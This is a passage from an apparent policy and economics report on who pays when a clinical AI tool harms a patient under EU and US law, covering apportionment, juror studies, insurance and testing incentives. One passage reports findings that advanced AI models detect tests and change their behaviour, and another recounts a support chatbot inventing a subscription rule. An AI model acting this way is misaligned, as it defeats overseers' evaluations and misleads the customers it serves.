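The 27 member states must have national laws implementing the directive in force by December 9, 2026. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs by mid-August. Several others, including the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, had published bills. The Bundestag passed the German law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that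 the German law covers apps, software and AI from December 9.

Other countries will probably be late. On December 4, Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no significant progress in 13 states, including France, Spain and Poland. Until a state passes a law implementing the Directive, a patient there generally can't enforce it against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

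The national laws will also differ, although the Directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Finland's draft omits the development risk defence, as the Directive allows under certain conditions. Faegre Drinker reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the presumption for complex cases, so ordinary difficulty in proving a claim might be enough to trigger it. Danish courts could order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finnish courts could order only the disclosure of existing evidence. Patients with the same injury from the same tool could therefore get different results in Finland and Denmark.

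### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second directive in September 2022 for fault-based claims, the kind a patient would bring against a hospital. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces a recital describing it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for damage caused by AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

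Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. The court could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output, or its failure to produce one. To obtain this second presumption, the claimant would have had to establish the fault, show that it had probably influenced the system, and prove that the output or its absence led to the harm.

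The hospital could have argued that the presumption did not apply, although the proposal's wording on failure to produce an output seems to describe a missing alert exactly. The recitals excluded harm that followed from a human assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice, and the nurse, seeing no alert, had judged that the patient could wait. The proposal would have been more useful to people harmed by systems that act without a human decision, such as a patient whose insulin pump chose the wrong dose using settings a clinic had carelessly entered.

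Claims against deployers therefore depend on national fault law, except in areas such as discrimination, where EU law already shifts the burden of proof once the claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination. National judges will have to decide what a deployer should have tested, and who loses if nobody can reconstruct what the system did.

German medical law presumes an error when a risk that the hospital could fully control causes an injury. Hospital equipment often falls under that rule, but a hospital could argue that it does not fully control a model it cannot inspect. The law also presumes that staff did not take a necessary measure if they did not record it. If a nurse should have examined a patient and the file records no examination, the hospital would have to prove that one took place.

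Germany's government may revisit AI liability. According to expert statements to the Bundestag on the new product law, the governing parties promised in their coalition agreement to examine whether the rules need changing at the European level.

### American product law and the federal bills

American states developed strict liability for defective products long before software was common. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), an exploding-bottle case, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread the cost among the public. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) think this argument also applies to most companies that train or offer AI, but note that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products.

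A patient injured through the use of a clinical AI tool must show that the tool counts as a product under general product law, and most courts have hesitated to treat health-care software as one. If he succeeds, many states also require him to show that the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. For a closed model, that would normally require discovery and an expert. Outside studies might help him, since the published NEWS formula gave earlier warning than Epic's closed index, and he could present it as the safer design. The vendor would answer that NEWS is a separate product rather than an alternative design for its own.

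Federal bills on liability differ mainly in whom they would protect. The RISE Act would shield developers when a professional uses their product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. It would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system, which resembles the European rule. A House Democrat's draft from October 2026 would also make it easier to sue developers. Congress has passed none of them.

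### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

In 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) reports that the new act drops the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk management and impact assessments. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission still objects to the narrower law.

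Section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* deals with liability. It applies when someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination law over an important decision, such as hiring or renting, that an automated system materially influenced. Both the developer and the deployer can be liable, and the court must divide fault between them according to their relative fault. (The act's "developer" includes a firm that sells or licenses the system, so it covers the vendor.)

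The section also voids any contract that makes one of them cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory conduct. Suppose a hiring tool unlawfully screens out older applicants, and a court sets one applicant's damages at $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor. Elsewhere, an employer that had promised to indemnify the vendor could have to pay the full $100,000. In Colorado, the vendor would have to bear its own $70,000, though it could still buy insurance.

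A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed, documented or contracted for. If the deployer used it in another way, an indemnity protecting the developer remains valid only if the developer had given the deployer the information the act requires, including the system's known limitations.

The act does not explain how to measure the fault of an employer that could not have detected the bias. This matters because a disparate impact claim does not require carelessness. A court might assign most of the fault to the vendor, which designed the tool, or it might blame the employer for not comparing rejection rates by age, which the employer could have done without seeing the model. If courts take the second view, employers will have to test for bias. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects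 the liability rules to push firms towards governance measures that the act no longer requires.

Colorado's rule would not help the patient in the example, who is suing for negligence, not discrimination. Other parts of the act exempt most hospital uses and all devices under FDA oversight. The hospital's promise to indemnify the vendor would therefore still be valid, and the hospital would still pay $900,000 of the $1 million.

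### How American states divide the damages

Apportionment rules matter most when one defendant cannot pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, while under joint and several liability, any one of them can owe the patient the full damages. Many states have adopted a compromise, and a common one imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

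The table shows what the patient could collect if damages were $1 million and the jury assigned 60% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the developer.

| Rule | If the vendor is bankrupt | If the hospital is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $700,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |

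The 51% rule protects the patient against a small vendor's bankruptcy but not against the hospital's.

States also differ on how the patient's own fault affects his damages. Suppose the jury assigns him 10% of the fault because he did not call the nurse again when he felt worse. In most states he would lose $100,000 of the $1 million. In the few states that still follow contributory negligence, he would get nothing. Many states reduce his damages in proportion to his fault but bar recovery once his share reaches 50% or 51%.

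Respondeat superior can push an employer over one of these thresholds by adding an employee's share of the fault to the employer's own. Pennsylvania makes a defendant jointly and severally liable at 60% or more of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues recount *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% made the employer liable for all the damages. A nurse's share could likewise push a hospital over the threshold. The AI tool's errors add nothing to the hospital's share, because a jury cannot assign fault to software.

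### Where jurors put the machine's share

Jurors may still think that the machine was partly to blame. Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors allocate that blame in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online and paid to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data.

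The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the person using it and the system itself. The experimenters then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned some of the rules of apportionment and repeated the task, while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

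In the first round, 190 participants passed the checks on both of their cases, and 69 of them (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Participants assigned the AI some fault in about a quarter of all judgments, more often in the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm (40% for the manuscript and 37% for the deleted data) than in the kidnapping (16%) or diet (10%) cases.

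Who received that blame depends on how one counts it. Three participants first divided blame for the leaked manuscript the same way, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their second answers were quite different.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
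| Blame moves towards the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the company should take all the blame for what its AI did, the second and third answers both shift blame wrongly. By that standard, some of the AI's blame shifted in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Measured against proportional growth, blame shifted in only 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

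The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favour the company. The higher one counts people who only scaled up their first answer, and it depends on the disputed assumption that the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share. Even by the lower figure, victims can lose a lot of money. If the loss was $100,000, the participant who raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% reduced the compensation by $15,000.

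Learning the rules of apportionment had little effect on people's judgments. People who learned a rule with a sharp cut-off moved a party across it in 3.9% of their judgments, compared with 2.3% for people who did not learn it. Joint and several liability raised the share of verdicts favourable to the victim by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, although the study was too small to exclude an effect of several points in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would probably not invent fault to make a rich company pay. They propose joint and several liability for companies and users that handle generative AI carelessly, which would protect victims when blame moves to a user who cannot pay. It would not help in the 23 judgments where blame moved only to the victim.

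The participants read short descriptions without lawyers, witnesses or discussion with other jurors, and none of the cases involved a hospital. But the hospital and its nurse are in the user's position, and the vendor is in the company's. If jurors react the same way to a silent warning tool, they would shift some of the tool's share of the fault to the nurse, and the hospital would pay it as her employer. In Pennsylvania, a hospital with 45% of the fault and a nurse with 10% would together be below the threshold for owing the full damages. If the nurse's share rose to 20% because the jury could not blame the tool, the hospital would owe the full amount.

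### The hospital accident under both systems

The comparison below assumes that the vendor first sold the tool in 2027, and that the European hospital is in a country with a national law in force. The American hospital is in a state with proportionate liability and no special rule for medical AI. Both hospitals have promised to indemnify the vendor. The Directive does not cancel that promise, because it forbids only contracts that limit liability towards the injured person.

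| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the patient | The vendor, in full, if the tool was defective and caused the harm; the hospital if it or its staff were careless | Each party that the jury finds liable, for its own share |
| What he must prove against the vendor | A defect and a causal link, or that they are likely if proof is excessively difficult | Carelessness, or a defect if the court treats the tool as a product, and a causal link |
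| What he must prove against the hospital | Fault and a causal link under national law, with whatever presumptions it offers | The hospital's or the nurse's carelessness and a causal link |
| Who bears the cost of opacity | The vendor, once he shows that a defect and a causal link are likely; otherwise mostly the patient | Mostly the patient, who must pay experts to work out what went wrong |
| Who pays in the end | Possibly the hospital, through the indemnity or a claim for contribution | Mostly the hospital: $900,000 of $1 million in the example |

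## The argument that deployer liability produces safety effort

In both the United States and Europe, the hospital may end up paying for most of the patient's injury. Supporters of deployer liability see this as a benefit because it gives the hospital a financial reason to prevent harm. But the hospital's incentive is to avoid paying, and it may find it cheaper to improve its records than to make care safer.

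The argument that liability produces safety effort, and not only defensive paperwork, needs four premises:

1. The deployer bears the loss when its AI system harms someone.
2. The deployer can reduce that loss by taking precautions.
3. Courts can tell real care from a record of care.
4. Nobody else could reduce the loss more cheaply.

A hospital that does not bear the loss has no financial reason to prevent it, and one that cannot reduce the loss will just pay it. If courts cannot tell whether a hospital took care or only documented it, the hospital will do whichever costs less. If the vendor could prevent the harm at a tenth of the hospital's cost, making the hospital prevent it is wasteful, unless the hospital can pay the vendor to do it instead.

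### Why a liable hospital might take more care

The hospital controls how its staff use the tool and holds its own patients' records. Some of its precautions are cheap compared with the harm they could prevent, like the $8,000 check on surgical patients that the hospital in the example skipped.

Patients cannot take these precautions themselves, and they cannot put much pressure on the hospital as customers. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a case where customers had that power. In April 2025, a customer service chatbot for the coding tool Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many programmers cancelled, and the company apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies. No lawsuit was needed because the people affected were paying customers who noticed the problem and could leave. A ward patient may not know that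 a tool is in use. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that letting the loss fall on people in that position achieves nothing, and that responsibility should move to the developer and the deployer.

The hospital's liability might also give the vendor a reason to make its tool safer. Suppose a tool's failures injure ten patients a year and the hospital pays $200,000 for each. A rival tool that injured only six would save the hospital $800,000 a year, so the hospital could pay a good deal more for it. Vendors competing for the contract would need evidence that their tools were safer. Hospitals would have a reason to ask for results on surgical patients, reports of failures elsewhere and notice of updates.

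Herbosch thinks this kind of market pressure might be enough if deployers were well informed and harm fell only on them. Making the hospital pay for its patients' injuries meets the second condition but does not make the hospital well informed. A developer cannot fully predict what its system will do, so it cannot fully inform the buyer. Herbosch therefore wants developers to face liability as well, with their share reduced if the deployer was careless.

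### What a court has to observe

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard economic model. An injurer spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both the precautions and the harm. Its costs then match society's, so it chooses the best level of care. Under negligence, the court sets the required standard at that same level. The injurer meets the standard to avoid liability and spends no more, because it owes nothing for the harm that remains. In theory, both rules produce the same level of care.

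The two rules require different things of a court, however. Under strict liability, the judge only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, the judge must also determine the best level of care and how much care the injurer took. If a court cannot observe some part of that care, it cannot include it in the standard, and the injurer has no legal reason to provide it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. In a hospital, it might be how closely a manager reads the monthly comparison of alerts and outcomes. The file can show that she received it, but not how closely she read it. Under strict liability, the hospital gains if she reads it carefully, even though no court will examine this.

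### Testing or paperwork: a worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of this difference. An AI tool harms ten patients a year at a hospital, and each harm costs $200,000. All ten sue, and under a negligence rule the court finds the hospital at fault half the time. Real testing costs $300,000 a year and prevents four of the harms. Paperwork costs $50,000 and prevents none, but it lowers the chance that a court finds fault from 50% to 25%.

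| What the hospital does | Harms a year | Yearly cost under negligence | Yearly cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Real testing | 6 | $900,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Paperwork | 10 | $550,000 | $2,050,000 |

If the hospital tests the system, it pays $300,000 for the tests. Under negligence, it also pays for half of the six remaining harms, or $600,000. Under strict liability, it pays for all six, or $1,200,000, in addition to the tests.

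Testing is worth doing because it costs $300,000 and prevents $800,000 of harm. Under a negligence rule, a hospital would still choose the paperwork, which would save it $350,000 compared with testing but result in four more injured patients. Doing both would cost $650,000, which is still more than paperwork alone. Under strict liability, testing is the cheapest choice, and spending $50,000 on paperwork would not reduce the damages because they no longer depend on fault.

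The example somewhat understates the case for negligence law, because it assumes that real testing does not improve the hospital's chances in court. If courts recognised good testing and found a hospital that did it at fault only 20% of the time, testing would cost $540,000, narrowly less than paperwork. So courts only need to reward real care somewhat more than they reward a record of it. On the other hand, even modestly convincing paperwork can distort the hospital's choice. If it reduced the chance of a fault finding only from 50% to 42%, it would cost $890,000 and would still be cheaper than testing at the original figures.

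The results also depend on how well testing works. Under negligence, if courts give no credit for testing, it would have to prevent eight of the ten harms to become the cheapest option. Under strict liability, preventing two would be enough.

If testing prevents nothing, a hospital that tests faces a total cost of $1,300,000 under negligence and $2,300,000 under strict liability, so it has no reason to test under either rule. Under negligence it would still buy the paperwork, for a total of $550,000, and under strict liability it would do nothing and pay $2,000,000. Strict liability removes the advantage of paperwork, but it cannot make an ineffective precaution prevent harm. How often supervisors can catch an opaque system's errors therefore matters as much as the choice of rule.

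Strict liability could still reduce harm in that case by making the hospital use the tool less. Shavell points out that negligence gives injurers too little reason to limit a risky activity, because a careful injurer does not pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the tool saves the hospital $1,000,000 a year in staff time, and testing is useless. Under negligence, the hospital would keep the tool, since paperwork and damages would cost only $550,000. Under strict liability, it would pay $2,000,000 and would probably drop the tool, which is the right result if the tool has no other benefits.

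But tools often have other benefits, many of which go to someone other than the hospital. If the same tool also prevented $3,000,000 of harm to other patients, it would be worth keeping. A hospital that paid for the ten harms and earned nothing for the injuries the tool prevented might drop it anyway. Herbosch raises this as a complication for strict liability, because AI systems often benefit people other than the firms that build and use them.

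### Effort that leaves no record

In the worked example, the hospital compares testing and paperwork as separate expenses. On a real ward the same people often have to do both, and paperwork takes time away from patients. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem for employees who divide their attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

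Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardised tests do not capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right, and that the best contract may be a fixed wage even when one task can be measured well. In general, the case for rewarding any one task weakens as the other tasks competing for a worker's attention become harder to measure.

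A court judging negligence is in a similar position to the school authority. It can easily see a signed policy, a training register and a validation report, but it can hardly see whether a senior nurse encourages her colleagues to check on a patient who feels unwell. If a hospital's quality team has 40 hours a week and the hospital's lawyers ask for ten more hours of documentation, those hours have to come from other work, quite possibly visits to the wards.

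The same is true of checks that courts do value. If a nurse examines every patient with a low score more carefully, other patients wait longer. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) includes this effect in a model of liability. According to the paper, earlier research on liability contracts rarely considered it.

The teacher example suggests that weak liability could be better than strong liability wherever most of the useful care leaves no record, but only if people would take that care anyway, just as a fixed wage is a good contract only for teachers who would teach well without a bonus. Many nurses and doctors would, since they care whether a patient survives even without the threat of a lawsuit. But the people who set a hospital's budget have to weigh safety against other spending, and without liability they would probably fund unrecorded care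 less often.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. A hospital could have a compliance officer write the documents and leave testing and ward visits to staff who are not assessed on paperwork. This would protect the clinicians' time but not the hospital's budget. In the worked example, a hospital facing negligence claims would still gain more from a second compliance officer than from a second analyst.

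### Tests that become evidence

The argument so far assumes that every injured patient sues. In practice, many never learn that a tool was used. Testing can change that, and so lead to more claims, by producing a list of the patients the tool failed. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) analyse this problem for firms whose employees break the law, building on a 1994 article by Arlen. Monitoring deters some employees from wrongdoing, but it also makes the authorities more likely to discover the wrongs that still happen, for which the firm has to pay.

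In their example, a firm that does not monitor has five wrongs a year, and the authorities detect one in five, so it expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, it has only three wrongs, but the authorities detect half of them, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm will therefore not monitor, and raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

The same thing could happen in a hospital, even under strict liability. Suppose that without testing, only two of the ten injured patients find out about the tool and sue, which costs the hospital $400,000. Testing reduces the injuries to six, but the test records help four of those patients sue. The hospital then pays $800,000 in damages and $300,000 for the tests. A legislature might try to offset the missing claims by multiplying damages by five. Not testing would then cost $2,000,000 and testing $4,300,000,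 so the hospital would have an even stronger reason not to test.

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make some of the liability depend on whether the firm monitored. If a firm that monitors properly owes nothing for the wrongs it uncovers, its records cannot make it liable for them. But a court then has to decide what proper monitoring is, which brings back the difficulty of distinguishing care from records of care. They therefore prefer a mixed rule for most purposes. Every firm would pay for the harm, which encourages prevention, and a firm that failed to monitor, investigate or report would pay considerably more.

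Applied to the ward, such a rule would make the hospital compensate every patient the tool harmed, and pay a penalty if it had not compared alerts with outcomes or had hidden the results. The parallel is imperfect because monitoring can deter a dishonest employee but not software. Monitoring a tool reduces harm only if the hospital acts on the results, for example by changing the alert threshold. But the hospital has much the same reason as an employer to avoid creating records that could be used against it.

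Another remedy is to keep the test results out of court, as the magistrate judge did with Workday's bias tests. Several American states have given companies a similar privilege for audits of their own compliance with environmental law. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that those privileges do not give firms the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. A privilege also withholds evidence that an injured patient may need, which weakens the hospital's incentive to prevent the injury.

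### When the vendor has the knowledge and the hospital the authority

The argument assumes that the deployer can reduce the loss at least as cheaply as anyone else. This is doubtful for a closed tool, and whether it holds depends on the weakness. The hospital can correct a badly chosen threshold or blood pressures entered an hour late more cheaply than anyone else can. But a vendor that receives reports from many hospitals is much more likely than any one of them to notice a very rare failure.

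Economists often look for the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply. Shavell notes that this idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, but preventing many failures on the ward requires both the vendor to find the weakness and the hospital to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that where several parties can reduce harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little. It adds that the person who approves the last step is often exposed to liability while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

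Arlen and MacLeod, in *Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, study a similar split in American health care. Managed care organisations are insurers that review the treatments doctors propose and can refuse to pay for them. The doctor has the expertise, and the insurer has some authority over the patient's treatment. Contracts cannot specify exactly how much a doctor should learn or how an insurer should use its authority. In their model, patients get the right care only if both the doctor and the insurer are liable for their own negligence. Exempting the insurer distorts both its use of authority and the doctor's investment in expertise.

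The vendor is in roughly the doctor's position because it knows the model, and the hospital is in roughly the insurer's because it has authority over the model's use. Arlen and MacLeod also find that the insurer can bear liability for a doctor's negligence if the two can penalise each other by contract, and that this works better when the doctor could not afford the damages. By analogy, making only the hospital liable could work if its contract made the vendor pay for the vendor's own carelessness. But some of the vendor's most important work, such as looking for weaknesses after the sale, is hard to write into a contract. In an earlier article, *Malpractice Liability for Physicians and Managed Care Organizations* (2003), Arlen and MacLeod argue that markets and contracts fail to produce the best care for this reason, even when patients know the risks.

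*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of the AI industry that does not include a court. In Tsoy's model, a developer supplies a language model to several competing firms. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms can pay for more training of their own before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through penalties or lost reputation but cost the developer nothing directly. The developer still gains from making the language model safer, because the firms will pay more for it.

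In this model, competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the developer may spend too little. Suppose extra training would cost the developer $600,000 and save its customers $1,000,000 in total. The developer has to pay for the training before it knows its fees. If it expects to bargain for only half of the savings, or $500,000, it will not do the training, although the developer and its customers together would be $400,000 better off.

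Tsoy finds that the outcome is similar if the developer is liable for the accidents, because it recovers the cost through higher fees. This is probably too optimistic about closed tools, because it assumes that customers know how safe the model is and pay accordingly. A hospital cannot offer the right price for safety it cannot observe. Tsoy also assumes that firms can retrain the model on their own data, which the hospital in the example cannot do. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum level of safety does raise safety spending, though a strict one lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

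Nguyen and colleagues take a firmer view of the companies that train and offer generative AI. They think joint and several liability would lead these companies, whatever their size, to spend more on making models safe and on insurance, and that this would justify slower deployment.

### What vendor contracts do to the loss

Liability law determines whom the patient can sue, but contracts do much to determine who finally bears the loss. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way firms in the AI supply chain divide liability. A&O Shearman describes the firms between a model's developer and its final users as a "squeezed middle". Such a firm has obligations to its own customers but may not be able to pass the cost back to a larger supplier.

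The hospital has less room than most deployers to limit its liability, because English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. An employer or a shop can try to limit its liability to customers through its terms. The vendor's standard terms also cap what the hospital can recover, as in the running example.

Because contracts can cap what the vendor owes, the deployer often bears more of the loss than the legal rules alone would suggest, and the vendor has less reason to be careful. Suppose a hospital pays $2,000,000 a year in damages and the vendor's carelessness accounts for 30% of it. Without a cap, the vendor would owe the hospital $600,000. If the contract caps the amount at a year's licence fee of $100,000, the vendor would not spend $200,000 to fix the weakness behind those damages unless it feared losing customers. Once its liability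 reaches the cap, further injuries add nothing to what it owes the hospital.

A hospital that understood this would want a higher cap and might pay more for one. Whether it can get one depends on its size and its choice of vendors. A large hospital group might be able to negotiate, but a small rural hospital that needs a tool compatible with its records system probably has to accept the standard terms.

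Some AI companies accept liability for their customers' losses, but mostly for harms other than injuries to patients. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Adobe, Microsoft and Google offer business customers protection against copyright claims over the output of some of their AI products. It treats such a promise as a sign that the company has checked its rights to the training data. This is a reasonable inference, since a company that had been careless about copyright would be taking a large risk by making the promise. A similar promise covering patients' injuries would be an equally useful sign that a vendor had tested its tool.

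Even then, the terms would matter as much as the promise. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, studies firms that use generative AI for expert work and accept liability to show that their own staff could still do the work if the AI failed. Bauer argues that contract law's rules on liability caps, standard terms and penalty clauses limit how much such a commitment can show. A vendor's promise capped at one year's fees would tell the hospital little, because a vendor with a bad tool could afford to make it too.

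### What insurance does to the loss

Hospitals also pass much of the loss to insurers. Insurance protects a hospital from ruin and makes patients more likely to get their money, but it also reduces what the hospital loses by being careless. Suppose the hospital in the worked example is strictly liable and its insurer pays everything above the first $50,000 of each claim. Apart from its premium, the hospital pays $500,000 a year if it does nothing and $600,000 if it tests, of which $300,000 is for the tests and $300,000 goes towards the six remaining claims. It would therefore stop testing.

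The insurer has a reason to encourage testing, which would cut its payments from $1,500,000 to $900,000. It could offer the hospital a discount of, say, $300,000 for testing, and both would gain. But the insurer must be able to tell a real test from a file that describes one, a task that negligence law gives to a judge. The insurer has some advantages over a judge. It can demand the raw results before the policy starts, compare many hospitals and refuse to renew, and it loses its own money if it is fooled.

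Under a negligence rule, however, the insurer has the same reason as the hospital to prefer paperwork. With the same $50,000 deductible, it would expect to pay $750,000 a year if the hospital did nothing, $450,000 if it tested and $375,000 if it bought the paperwork. An insurer that cared only about its payments would therefore give the biggest discount for the paperwork. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), which examines whether insurers could act as private regulators of AI developers, warns that insurers have sometimes helped clients argue their way out of liability. It argues that no-fault liability generally makes insurers better regulators because it leaves less room for such arguments.

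Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them an optional exclusion. With it, a business's general liability policy no longer covers injuries and other losses arising from generative AI. The exclusion probably matters more for a chatbot on a hospital's website than for a deterioration score used on the ward, because hospitals normally cover patient care through a separate professional liability policy and the score may not count as generative AI.

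An exclusion makes the deployer bear the whole loss, as the first premise requires, only if the deployer can pay it. If testing prevents only four in ten harms, a clinic with $500,000 in assets and $2,000,000 in expected claims will go bankrupt whether or not it tests. It therefore has little financial reason to spend $300,000 on tests, and most of its injured patients will go uncompensated.

Other insurers have begun to sell policies written for AI. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on one from the Canadian firm Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers claims against a company whose AI tool underperforms. It pays only if the tool does worse than the insurer expected when the policy began. Cover like this could encourage real testing, because someone has to measure the tool's performance before the policy begins. It could help a hospital whose tool got worse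 after an update, but not one whose tool missed three-quarters of patient deteriorations when the vendor had documented that miss rate in advance.

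## Whether a supervisor can catch the errors of an opaque system

Hospitals and insurers usually have only a tool's outputs and patients' records to measure its performance with. How much liability can achieve depends on how many errors people can catch from this information, because a hospital that cannot find errors has no useful precaution to take.

### What a clean test shows

If a hospital checks *n* cases typical of those the tool will handle and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the failure rate is *p*, and this chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand cases without a failure rule out only rates above 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. If the hospital finds one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

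Someone also has to recognise a failure. On the ward this is fairly easy afterwards, since the records show who got worse. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, a pharmacist would have to read the answers. At two minutes each, 30,000 answers would take 1,000 hours.

Finding a common weakness takes far fewer cases, but only patients who deteriorated count. The hospital in the example tested its tool silently on 3,000 patients, of whom about 36 would deteriorate at the rate of 12 in 1,000. If a fifth of the patients were surgical, about seven of those deteriorations would be surgical. A sound tool that catches 24% of deteriorations would miss all seven 15% of the time, while one that catches only 6% would miss all seven 65% of the time. Seven misses out of seven would therefore have been a good reason to worry, but not proof of a weakness. If the hospital had run the test for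 three months instead of two, it would have had about 11 surgical deteriorations, and a sound tool would miss all 11 less than 5% of the time.

### Why the result may not last

A tool can do worse on new patients than on those it was tested on. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat expert ophthalmologists in training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Testing a tool on a hospital's own patients avoids this problem at first, but it can return when the hospital opens a new ward or changes how nurses enter readings.

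Updates cause a similar problem. If the vendor changes the model every three months, a hospital with 1,500 patients a month sees only 4,500 patients per version. Even a perfect record on 4,500 patients cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 2,000. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes FDA guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which the maker of a device sets out its planned changes, how it will validate them and what risks they carry. A hospital would also need notice of each change to know that its earlier results no longer applied.

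The most advanced AI models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

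Chatbots and AI agents may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A simple warning score that turns pulse and temperature into a number cannot detect a test. Even with a language model, a hospital can largely avoid the problem by running it silently on live records, because the model then receives the same input as in ordinary work. The vendor's own tests are more vulnerable, particularly if they use invented patients.

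### People checking a machine's advice

A tool with a known error rate could still be safe if staff caught its errors, but experiments on radiologists suggest they often don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

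| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated total over the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 correct suggestions and the 12 wrong ones. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. On this estimate, the very experienced radiologists did barely better than that, and the others did worse, partly because they also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

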